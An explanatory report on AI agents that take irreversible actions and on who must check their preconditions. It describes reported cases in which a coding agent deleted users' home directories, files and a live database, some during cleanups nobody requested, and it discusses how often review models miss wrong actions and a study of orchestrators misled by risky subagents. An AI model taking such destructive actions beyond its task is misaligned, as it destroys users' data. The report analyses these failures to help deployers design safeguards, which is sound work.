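Within a week of the card's publication on 9 July, users were reporting that Sol had deleted their data. Ticong describes three cases. In the first, the agent completed Joey Kudish's task correctly, then deleted files from his home directory during a cleanup he had not requested. He recovered the files from backups. In the second, an agent emptied Bruno Lemos's live database by running destructive tests. In the third, Matt Shumer, a technology investor, had given the agent full access to his Mac, and it deleted almost all his files with an `rm -rf` command, which bypasses the Trash.

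OpenAI investigated a handful of reports of deletions. Willison (2026) reproduces the explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind Codex. The deletions most commonly happened in full-access mode, with no sandbox and no review model. The model tried to change `$HOME`, the variable that holds the location of the user's home directory, to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted `$HOME` by mistake.

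The false precondition in these cases was that `$HOME` now pointed to the temporary folder. Printing the variable just before the deletion would have exposed the error. The users had switched off every other check, so the model's own check was the only one left. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that OpenAI planned a new developer message (instructions that the model receives before the user's), safer default permissions and further safeguards. If OpenAI uses the new message to tell the model to take more care with deletions, it will restore some of the cautious prompting it had removed.

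The reports do not establish that Sol is worse than its predecessors. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user's forum post from March, describes a similar mass deletion by GPT-5.4, also with full access. Lemos wrote that no other model had done this to him, but that is one person's experience. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol users report missing files, deleted databases* cautions that there is no statistically reliable evidence that the model was at fault. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive on the model's rapid growth that week, and more use leads to more accidents even if the accident rate stays the same.

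New listings of the deletions don't add evidence. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, for example, classes them as an AI incident, but its summary is an AI-generated digest of press coverage. OpenAI's own tests are better evidence of a change between versions than the users' reports, which show how much a deployer can lose when the model's self-check is the only safeguard.

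### What the other checks then have to catch

In this example, an agent prepares 10,000 irreversible calls, and 200 of them rest on a false precondition. These numbers are illustrative, but the review model's miss rate of 17 per cent is Anthropic's figure for auto mode.

| | With a self-check | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Calls with a false precondition | 200 | 200 |
| Caught by the self-check (90%) | 180 | 0 |
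| Reach the review model | 20 | 200 |
| Pass the review model (17%) | about 3 | 34 |

In general, if *N* is the number of calls, *f* the share with a false precondition, *m*ₛ the miss rate of the self-check and *m*ᵣ that of the review model, the number of wrong actions that go ahead is

*N* × *f* × *m*ₛ × *m*ᵣ

Losing the self-check raises *m*ₛ from 0.1 to 1, so accidents increase tenfold however good the reviewer is. To make up for it, the deployer would need a reviewer that misses 1.7 per cent instead of 17. An acting model that makes fewer mistakes could offset part of the loss. If the new version bases only 100 calls on a false precondition but checks none of them, 17 go through, which is still five times as many as before.

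The calculation assumes that the reviewer's miss rate stays the same, but the rate may change. Anthropic measured it on actions that a model had proposed, so those actions had already passed any self-check the model made. Without that check, the reviewer also receives the 180 errors that the model used to catch, which may be easier or harder to catch than the original 20. The next table keeps the rate at 17 per cent for the original 20 errors and varies it for the other 180.

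| Miss rate on the 180 additional errors | Wrong actions that go ahead | Reviewer's overall miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12 | 6% |
| 17% | 34 | 17% |
| 40% | 75 | 38% |

The low rate is plausible for obvious errors, such as deleting a machine that is not on the user's list, and the high rate for errors that a model discovers by reading a tool's output, which auto mode's reviewer does not see.

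The way a new model writes can also affect the reviewer's miss rate. OpenAI found that Sol describes planned deletions more explicitly in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 does, which makes them easier for a monitor to detect. This does not help a reviewer that never reads the reasoning. A deployer therefore has to measure the miss rate again for each new acting model.

An exact code gate doesn't have this problem. It checks whether a balance is zero against the bank's record, so it returns the same result for the same call however carelessly the model prepared it. Suppose 120 of the 200 errors break conditions that the gate covers. The gate stops all 120 with or without a self-check. If the self-check catches 90 per cent of the other 80, 8 reach the reviewer and about 1 goes through. Without the self-check, all 80 reach the reviewer and about 14 go through.

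This protection covers only the listed conditions, and it works only if the gate's evidence comes from a source other than the model. In the identity check that Lim and colleagues tested, the evidence came from the model.

### Other losses

Some gates use evidence that the model collected while checking. For example, a gate might allow the agent to delete a server only if the log contains a process list with nothing running. The old model always requested that list without being prompted. If the new model doesn't, a strict gate blocks the deletion until the agent requests the list, but a lax gate might accept one from an hour earlier, when the server was idle. The harness should instead collect the evidence itself immediately before the call, as Claude Code does when it runs `git status`.

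Removing the model's self-check matters more for conditions that nobody listed, such as a warning in an account's nickname ("Tax money, do not close"). There may be no other check for these conditions, in which case every error that the self-check used to catch now goes through.

The remaining checks also block more calls. In the first example, the reviewer stops about 17 wrong calls when the model checks and 166 when it doesn't. At auto mode's false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, it stops about 39 of the 9,800 acceptable calls either way. Total blocks rise from about 56 to 205, and after a few blocks in a row the harness escalates to the user.

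The share of these blocks that are justified rises from 30 to 81 per cent, which might encourage users to take them seriously. But Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands the more prompts they had answered. If the harness asked users whether to allow each blocked call, and they refused 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, as those testers did overall, 143 of the 166 wrong calls would still go through. For irreversible actions, a block should therefore end the attempt unless the user starts a new, specific request.

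### Evidence from delegated agents

Checking can also decline when one model delegates to others. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents in which a main model, the orchestrator, divides work among four subagents. In every task, one subagent had a risky goal and the other three served the user. In one case, the user wanted to free disk space with a cleaning tool whose script deleted every cache directory. The orchestrator let one subagent run the script, and another subagent checked only after the deletion.

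The study tested 16 combinations of model and harness over 27,826 valid runs, and another model scored each run. One score covers checks that were absent, misdirected or too late. A second covers risky advice that the orchestrator failed to recognise or allowed to spread, and a third covers harm in the final state. Higher scores are worse. The averages below come from the published scores of the 16 systems.

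| Systems | Failure to check | Risky advice missed or spread | Final harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five that run GLM-4.7 or MiniMax-M2.5 | 52 | 54 | 35 |
| The other eleven | 23 | 25 | 18 |

Worse checking was correlated with more spread of risky advice and more harm, but the correlation comes almost entirely from two models, each the cheaper option in its family. A weaker model may check less and, for separate reasons, be easier to mislead, so the correlation doesn't show that worse checking caused the other problems.

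Among the other eleven systems, failure to check correlates only weakly with missed or spread advice (about 0.2) and negatively with final harm (about −0.4). Under the same harness, Kimi-K3 had a worse checking score than GPT-5.6 Sol (34.3 against 15.5) but caused less harm (12.6 against 20.5).

An experiment that changes only the amount of checking would be more convincing. Mao and colleagues came closer to this when they tested three defences, one of which made the orchestrator verify before it acted. That defence helped only when the harness returned enough evidence to the orchestrator.

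They also found that a completed check may not change the outcome. When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still acted on the risky response in 72.0 per cent of cases on average. Swapping the labels that showed each subagent's model family nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. Such a label is no evidence that advice is sound. If models rely on it anyway, they might also rely on the word "approved" from a gate, although nobody tested that here.

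### The case for a model that doesn't check

Some losses may be worth accepting, because a system is easier to audit when the model only proposes actions and code decides whether to run them. An auditor can read the gate's rules, replay a call and get the same verdict. A self-check leaves no comparable record, because the model may have considered a condition without writing anything down, or reported a check it didn't perform. Meyer's objection to duplicate tests also applies, since two parties who both check a condition may each come to rely on the other.

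Caution also has a drawback, and OpenAI's figures give some idea of it. Sol overwrote data more often than GPT-5.5, yet both models reached 0.44 on the combined score. If the combined score and the score for avoiding overwrites are shares of the same runs, the two models fully succeeded equally often, and Sol did the task correctly in 53 per cent of its runs without an overwrite (0.44 / 0.83), compared with 50 per cent for GPT-5.5 (0.44 / 0.88). Some users who can restore their files would accept more overwrites in return for an agent that needs less prompting.

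The argument works best for an agent with a few tools whose dangers are well understood, such as one that can only look up orders and issue refunds below a fixed limit. The deployer can list nearly every condition and have code test it. For an agent with a shell, the list will never be complete, and auditing the rules can't show which ones are missing. The model also doesn't become simpler inside, because it still has to choose the target, and its reasons are as hard to inspect as before.

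The argument shows that deployers should choose and design gates as if the model never checked preconditions itself. It doesn't justify telling the model to stop checking. A few extra reads before an irreversible action add very little overhead, and they are the only protection when a precondition is missing from the list.

### A procedure for changing models

Before switching, a deployer needs to find out which checks the old model was making without anyone having asked for them.

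1. **Fix the versions and settings.** A product name isn't enough. In August 2026, OpenAI put a new GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT while Codex kept the July one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the August versions, contains no test of overwriting or confirmation. Its safety tests also used the lowest reasoning settings, whereas OpenAI suspects that high effort contributes to severity-3 actions. The deployer should record the exact version, the system prompt and the reasoning effort, and test with those.

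2. **Prepare cases with a false precondition.** Good examples are a live database labelled "test", a backup that failed last night and two accounts with similar names. Some cases should break conditions that a gate covers, and others should break conditions that nobody has listed. The set also needs ordinary cases in which the agent ought to act.

3. **Run both models without the gates.** This must happen in a disposable copy of the environment, with no working credentials for real services. The gates can record what they would have refused, but they let every call through. If they stay on, they stop the errors they cover for both models, and a fall in checking doesn't show up. Each run should start at the beginning of the task, so that the new model doesn't inherit the old one's lookups.

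4. **Compare the actions and the lookups.** For each condition, the deployer counts how often each model read the relevant state before acting and how often it issued the wrong call. A model that stopped looking but happened to guess right will show up only in the first count.

Small tests can't settle this comparison. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the failure rate from *p*₁ to *p*₂, at the usual 5 per cent threshold for significance, each model needs about

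*n* = 7.84 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases. A rise from 10 to 20 per cent takes about 200 cases per model. A rise from 12 to 17 per cent, the size of the difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol in the overwrite test, takes nearly 800. A deployer who can't run that many should concentrate on the few actions that would do the most damage.

5. **Give every orphaned check an owner.** A check is orphaned if the old model made it, the new one doesn't and nothing else covers it. "The system" is not an owner. A particular person or team has to build the replacement and keep it working. For the invented bank agent, the list might be:

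| Check that the new model skips | Where it moves | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Read the pending debits before closing an account | A condition in the bank's own closing operation | The accounts database team |
| Confirm that a database is not in production | A code gate with a list of production addresses | The engineer who runs the harness |
| Notice the customer's nickname for the account | The confirmation prompt, which now displays it | The designer of the prompt |

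6. **Test again with the gates on.** This run reveals whether the new model recovers from refusals or keeps repeating the same call, and how many prompts reach the user. It is also the time to measure the review model's miss rate on the new model's errors.

The deployer should repeat the comparison after any substantial change to the system prompt or the harness. Editor J reports that in May 2026 two bugs made GPT-5.5 perform worse in Codex for about two days, although the model's name did not change. If an orphaned check still has no owner by the day of the switch, the deployer can keep the old model for that action or take the tool away from the new one.

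## Dividing responsibility among providers, deployers, services and users

Suppose an online shop's agent refunds £400 for a camera that the customer says she has sent back. One precondition is that the camera has reached the warehouse. Asking who is responsible for that precondition combines three questions:

- **Who performs the check?** Here, a code gate looks up the return in the warehouse's records.
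- **Who owns the check?** The shop's returns manager has to make sure that the gate is switched on, reads the right record and still works after an update.
- **Who pays if it fails?** The shop loses £400 if the camera never arrives, unless a contract or a court passes the loss to someone else.

Software can perform a check, but only a person or an organisation can be responsible for it or bear the loss if it fails. These roles often fall to different parties. A user who approves a refund on a confirmation prompt has performed a check, but she was not necessarily responsible for making sure the prompt displayed the right facts, nor should she necessarily bear the loss. Railway recovered PocketOS's data, which removed most of the loss but did not settle who should have checked the volume.

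### Principles for assigning the duty

Four principles are in common use. The duty can go to the party that has the evidence, the party that can stop the action, the party that can prevent the mistake most cheaply, or the party that gains from the action. For the camera, they point in different directions:

| Principle | Party it favours |
|---|---|
| Has the evidence | The warehouse, which scans each parcel |
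| Can stop the action | The shop's harness, or the payment company |
| Can prevent the mistake most cheaply | The harness, if it can read the warehouse's records |
| Gains from the action | The customer, who gets her money sooner, and the shop, which saves on staff |

The most common conflict is between evidence and control, when one party has the evidence and another can stop the action. The warehouse has the record of whether the camera has arrived but cannot stop a refund, so it has to supply that record and the harness has to act on it. The harness also controls actions that depend on the customer's wishes, but it can get evidence of those wishes only by asking her.

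The party that can build a safeguard with the least work may also not be the one that benefits most. Suppose a cloud host needs 60 working days to build a delay for deletions, while its 1,000 customers would need two days each, or 2,000 in total, to build their own substitutes. Customers get most of the benefit, so it makes sense for the host to build the delay and recover the cost through its prices.

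The four principles are easier to reconcile when each is applied to the question it suits best. Evidence and control determine who can perform a check, and cost helps to choose among those parties. Gain is a poor basis for deciding who should perform it, since the party that profits may know nothing about the target, but it is a fair reason to make that party pay. None of these principles determines who should own the check. The deployer usually should, because it chose the tools, credentials and services and can change them.

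### The case each party can make

A model provider is arguably less responsible for checking individual actions than for the model's general behaviour. It can argue that it knows the least about any single action, since the same model may work for a hospital, a bank and a student on the same day, and the provider can't know which of the student's databases holds her thesis. If it had to prevent every wrong deletion, it could only make the model more hesitant for everyone. But it can test a new version before release and warn deployers about what has become worse.

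Deployers decide whether the agent can move money, and up to what amount, so they can limit losses even from mistakes that nobody could have predicted from the provider's description of the model. They can still reasonably ask why they should be responsible for such mistakes, since they have to rely on that description and cannot repair the model they pay for.

Customers expect a bank to carry out a valid request from an authorised account. If the bank questioned their reasons, it would delay many legitimate payments and still know nothing about the conversation that led to the request. These are good reasons not to make services judge intent, but a service should still check its own records.

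Users delegate work to avoid doing it themselves, and they often cannot tell from an approval prompt what a command will do. But only they know what they meant, so they can't delegate confirming it. Users who turn off the sandbox and the review model also take on more of the risk, although the company that designed the switch decides how clearly to explain the consequences.

### What model providers undertake

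Anthropic claims that auto mode reduces risk for most users, but says it "does not eliminate risk" because it relies on classifiers. The company publishes test results but does not present them as a promised level of protection. In one exercise, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the review model with synthetic cases. The miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened the model, but Anthropic warns readers not to take 7 per cent as the rate on real traffic.

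The rest is up to deployers and users. Administrators can set the starting mode for a whole organisation, turn auto mode off, or add actions that the review model must never approve. A user who wants to run one of these actions has to leave auto mode or type the command herself, and she is then the only one checking it. Anthropic advises reviewing high-stakes production changes personally, but people missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's own test, so a deployer should not treat personal review as a complete safeguard.

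OpenAI takes on part of the responsibility by training its models not to overwrite users' data. It also lets developers write a confirmation policy for the model, and a developer who writes one is responsible for its list of actions that require confirmation.

Contracts deal mainly with who pays for losses. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, Stern and Greenwood (2025) examined the terms between model providers and companies that offer shopping agents. Many providers placed much of the liability on the agent company. Some terms included unlimited liability for certain claims and one-way indemnities, under which the agent company covers the provider's losses but not the reverse. Others were more even-handed. The terms also required agent companies to follow broad principles, such as complying with the law, that are hard to turn into code. A deployer that agrees to "comply with all laws"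 accepts a duty without learning which preconditions to check. Providers may have changed their terms since January 2025, so a deployer has to read its own contract.

Agent companies try to pass the risk on to their users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* says their methods include disclaimers, confirmation prompts, limits on purchase size and logs of the agent's actions. It notes that courts may refuse to enforce a disclaimer that puts all the risk on the user, under the contract law doctrine against extremely one-sided terms.

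### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, covers human oversight in Article 14 and the duties of deployers in Article 26. Both articles concern only high-risk systems, and neither applied yet in December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The listed areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An agent that assesses loan applications would probably count as high-risk, but one that issues refunds for cameras probably would not.

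In the Act, a provider is the company that supplies the whole AI system, which may not be the model provider. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's current text, requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in safeguards or specify ones for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to notice problems, override or reverse an output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

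Reversing and stopping don't help much with irreversible actions. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have reached a stop button in time. Article 14 explicitly requires a check beforehand only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. The article also requires safeguards to match the system's risks and autonomy, so a lawyer could argue that irreversible actions need a prior check too.

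*Article 26* of the EU AI Act comes closer to assigning responsibility. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions and give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If the instructions require an identity check before the agent rejects an application, a deployer that skips the check breaches its duty to follow them. A breach is much harder to establish when the instructions don't mention the precondition.

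A deployer can also become the provider under Article 25, which Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a lender that adapts a general-purpose agent to assess loans would become the provider. The original provider must then disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so a deployer should check the terms for this before building anything. The 2026 regulation made breaches of the duty to cooperate punishable by fines.

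Systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply are covered only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. It is unclear whether replacing the model inside an agent counts as a significant change. This matters to deployers who change models every few months.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

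The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes companies liable for damage that defective products cause to individuals. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Older summaries give 9 December, the date used before the Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* moved it by a day. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, and injured people sue under that law.

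The EU's new Product Liability Directive extends the definition of a product to software, according to the European Parliament's summary. DataGuidance's *EU* says the directive treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) reports that the directive also introduces duties to disclose evidence, presumptions that a product was defective, and liability for updates.

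If a home user's agent empties a folder without checking for links and destroys her family photographs, she could argue that the missing check made the agent defective. The disclosure duty might let her obtain logs to support this. PocketOS could not make such a claim because it is a company. The directive also excludes purely financial losses, such as a refund sent to the wrong person, and damage to data used for professional purposes.

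No court has yet decided what counts as a defect in a product whose behaviour varies. If an agent checks for links in 99 out of 100 runs, a court could judge the single failure, the failure rate, or the absence of a code gate that would have caught the failure. Judging the absence of a gate would give companies the clearest reason to add one.

### Errors under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

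The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, allows software to form a binding contract even if no human reviewed the software's actions. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every US state except New York have adopted it.

Section 10(2), which appears in the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent. Suppose a customer wants to return one concert ticket but types 11, and the seller's agent cancels all 11 at once. She can undo the effect of her mistake if the agent gave her no opportunity to prevent or correct it, and if she notifies the seller promptly, returns what she received and has not benefited from it. The seller cannot remove this right by contract.

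According to the drafters' comment, a confirmation screen is enough to defeat the customer's claim. The rule requires only that the customer had an opportunity to catch the error, so a seller could meet it with a prompt that most customers approve without reading. Such a prompt would be a poor check of the precondition but would still shift the risk back towards the customer.

The position is less clear if the software makes the mistake. The text refers to an error "made by the individual", and the drafters' comment leaves errors by the electronic agent to other rules, such as the general law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood and the Future of Privacy Forum read the section more broadly, so that a customer could also undo a shopping agent's mistaken purchase. The narrower reading fits the wording better in most states. But Public.Law's *NRS 719.270* shows that Nevada left out "by the individual",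 so Nevada's version may reach further. Stern and Greenwood call these rules largely untested.

Under the general law of mistake, what the other side knew can matter. Stern and Greenwood imagine an agent that books a hotel in Paris, France, for a customer who has a conference in Paris, Texas. If the booking includes a note about the Texas conference, the hotel arguably has reason to know of the mistake. The same reasoning could apply to any service that receives evidence of a false precondition with a request.

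Section 10(1) is the more useful part for businesses. Two parties can agree on a security procedure to detect errors. If only one party follows it, and the procedure would have exposed the error, that party can avoid the error's effect. For example, a shop and its supplier could agree that the shop's agent sends every order quantity twice and the supplier's system compares the two. If the shop's system garbles one of the numbers and the supplier never compares them, the shop can avoid the order. The parties can thus use their contract to set the check, who performs it and, in effect, who bears the loss if it is skipped.

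### California's AB 316 and other US law

Since 1 January 2026, California's Civil Code section 1714.46 (text at Public.Law) has barred defendants from arguing that an AI autonomously caused the harm. It applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it can cover a model provider, a deployer and a user in the same case. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

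The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) doesn't create a duty to check anything. It operates alongside an older rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. A claimant would still have to show that a careful deployer would have checked the precondition. The deployer can reply that the missing check didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that someone else was partly at fault. It will become harder to argue that a mistake was unforeseeable as more deletions make the news. Because fault can be shared, every party has a reason to keep a written record of who agreed to perform which checks, which a court will want to see when it divides the blame.

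The user's permission may not be enough. In March 2026, a federal court issued a preliminary injunction in a case between Amazon and Perplexity, a company with an AI shopping agent. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* reports the court's view that a user's permission does not override a merchant's express prohibition. A preliminary ruling does not settle the law, but a cautious deployer should make it a precondition that the service allows agents to take the action, and assign someone to read the service's terms.

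### A refund agent, check by check

The table below shows one way to divide responsibility in the camera example. The shop is the deployer, and a payment company carries out the refunds. A refund counts as irreversible here because the shop can get the money back only with the customer's help. The job titles are invented, but each stands for one person.

| Precondition | Who checks | Who owns the check | Record kept | If the check is unavailable |
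|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person asking placed the order | The login system, with a code sent to her phone | Customer accounts manager | Order number, time and method of login | No refund; the agent offers a call with staff |
| She wants a refund for this item | The customer, on a screen that shows the item and the amount | Designer of the refund screen | The screen as she saw it, and her answer | The harness saves the request and asks again later |
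| The item is back, or she may keep it | A code gate that reads the warehouse's records | Returns manager | The warehouse entry, or the policy rule that applied | The refund waits, for one working day at most, then staff decide |
| A claim that the item arrived damaged is plausible | A review model up to £100; a member of staff above that | Fraud manager | Photographs, verdict and reviewer | Staff decide |
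| The amount does not exceed what she paid, less earlier refunds | The payment company, in the same step as the refund | Payments engineer | The company's reply and the idempotency key | No refund; any retry uses the same key |
| The money returns to the card she paid with | The payment company | Head of finance | A reference to the original payment | The refund waits until staff arrange another method |

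The acting model performs none of these checks, though it should still look for anything odd. The review model is used only when the evidence needs interpretation.

The shop is responsible for all six checks, although the payment company performs two of them. The shop's payments engineer can't rewrite the payment company's software, but she can check in a test environment whether it rejects an excessive refund, and repeat the test when the company changes its interface. The contract should state who pays if the company sends the money twice despite receiving the same key. Otherwise, the shop has to argue about who pays after the money is gone.

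The records have to make sense to someone who wasn't there. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* asks what happens when nobody can explain what an agent agreed to or on whose authority. A log entry for a refund should identify the rule or person that approved it, the order, the amount and the evidence, rather than just read "refund approved".

A deployer is more likely to leave the last column blank than any other. If the warehouse database fails for four hours and the shop handles 50 refunds an hour, 200 refunds build up. At three minutes each, staff would need ten hours to clear them, so the harness should rerun the gate once the database is back, before staff review any refunds. The deadline keeps a refund from waiting indefinitely, which would amount to refusing it without anyone having decided to.

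### How shared duties become nobody's

Splitting a loss among several parties can remove each one's reason to prevent it. Suppose a check costs £2 per refund and prevents an average loss of £3. A shop that bears the whole loss will pay for the check. If the shop, the payment company and the warehouse each bear a third, each would save only £1 by paying £2, so none of them will pay for it alone. They could also agree to split the cost of the check, but someone has to propose it.

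People also check less carefully when they know that others are checking. Suppose one careful person would miss 10 per cent of wrong refunds. If three people share the job and each misses half because they count on the other two, 12.5 per cent (0.5³) get past all three even if their mistakes are independent, which is slightly worse than one careful person checking alone. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a similar complaint, that too many people stop worrying about an AI once a human looks over it. That human may assume that the software would have blocked anything dangerous.

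Contracts can have the same effect. A model provider's terms make the deployer responsible for safe use, the deployer's terms make the user responsible for mistakes, and the user sees a button marked "Approve". None of these terms requires anyone to check whether the camera is in the warehouse. The same could happen under the AI Act if a provider's instructions ask only for "appropriate oversight" and the deployer repeats the phrase in its own policy.

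Several parties can perform the same check, but it should have only one owner. Article 26 requires overseers to have competence, training, authority and support, which is a useful test for owners even where the Act doesn't apply. The returns manager in the table needs an alert when the gate fails and must be able to stop refunds. She can also test the check each month by entering a false return for a dummy order whose camera is still in the post. If the agent gets a refund through, she knows the check has stopped working before a real customer's refund depends on it.
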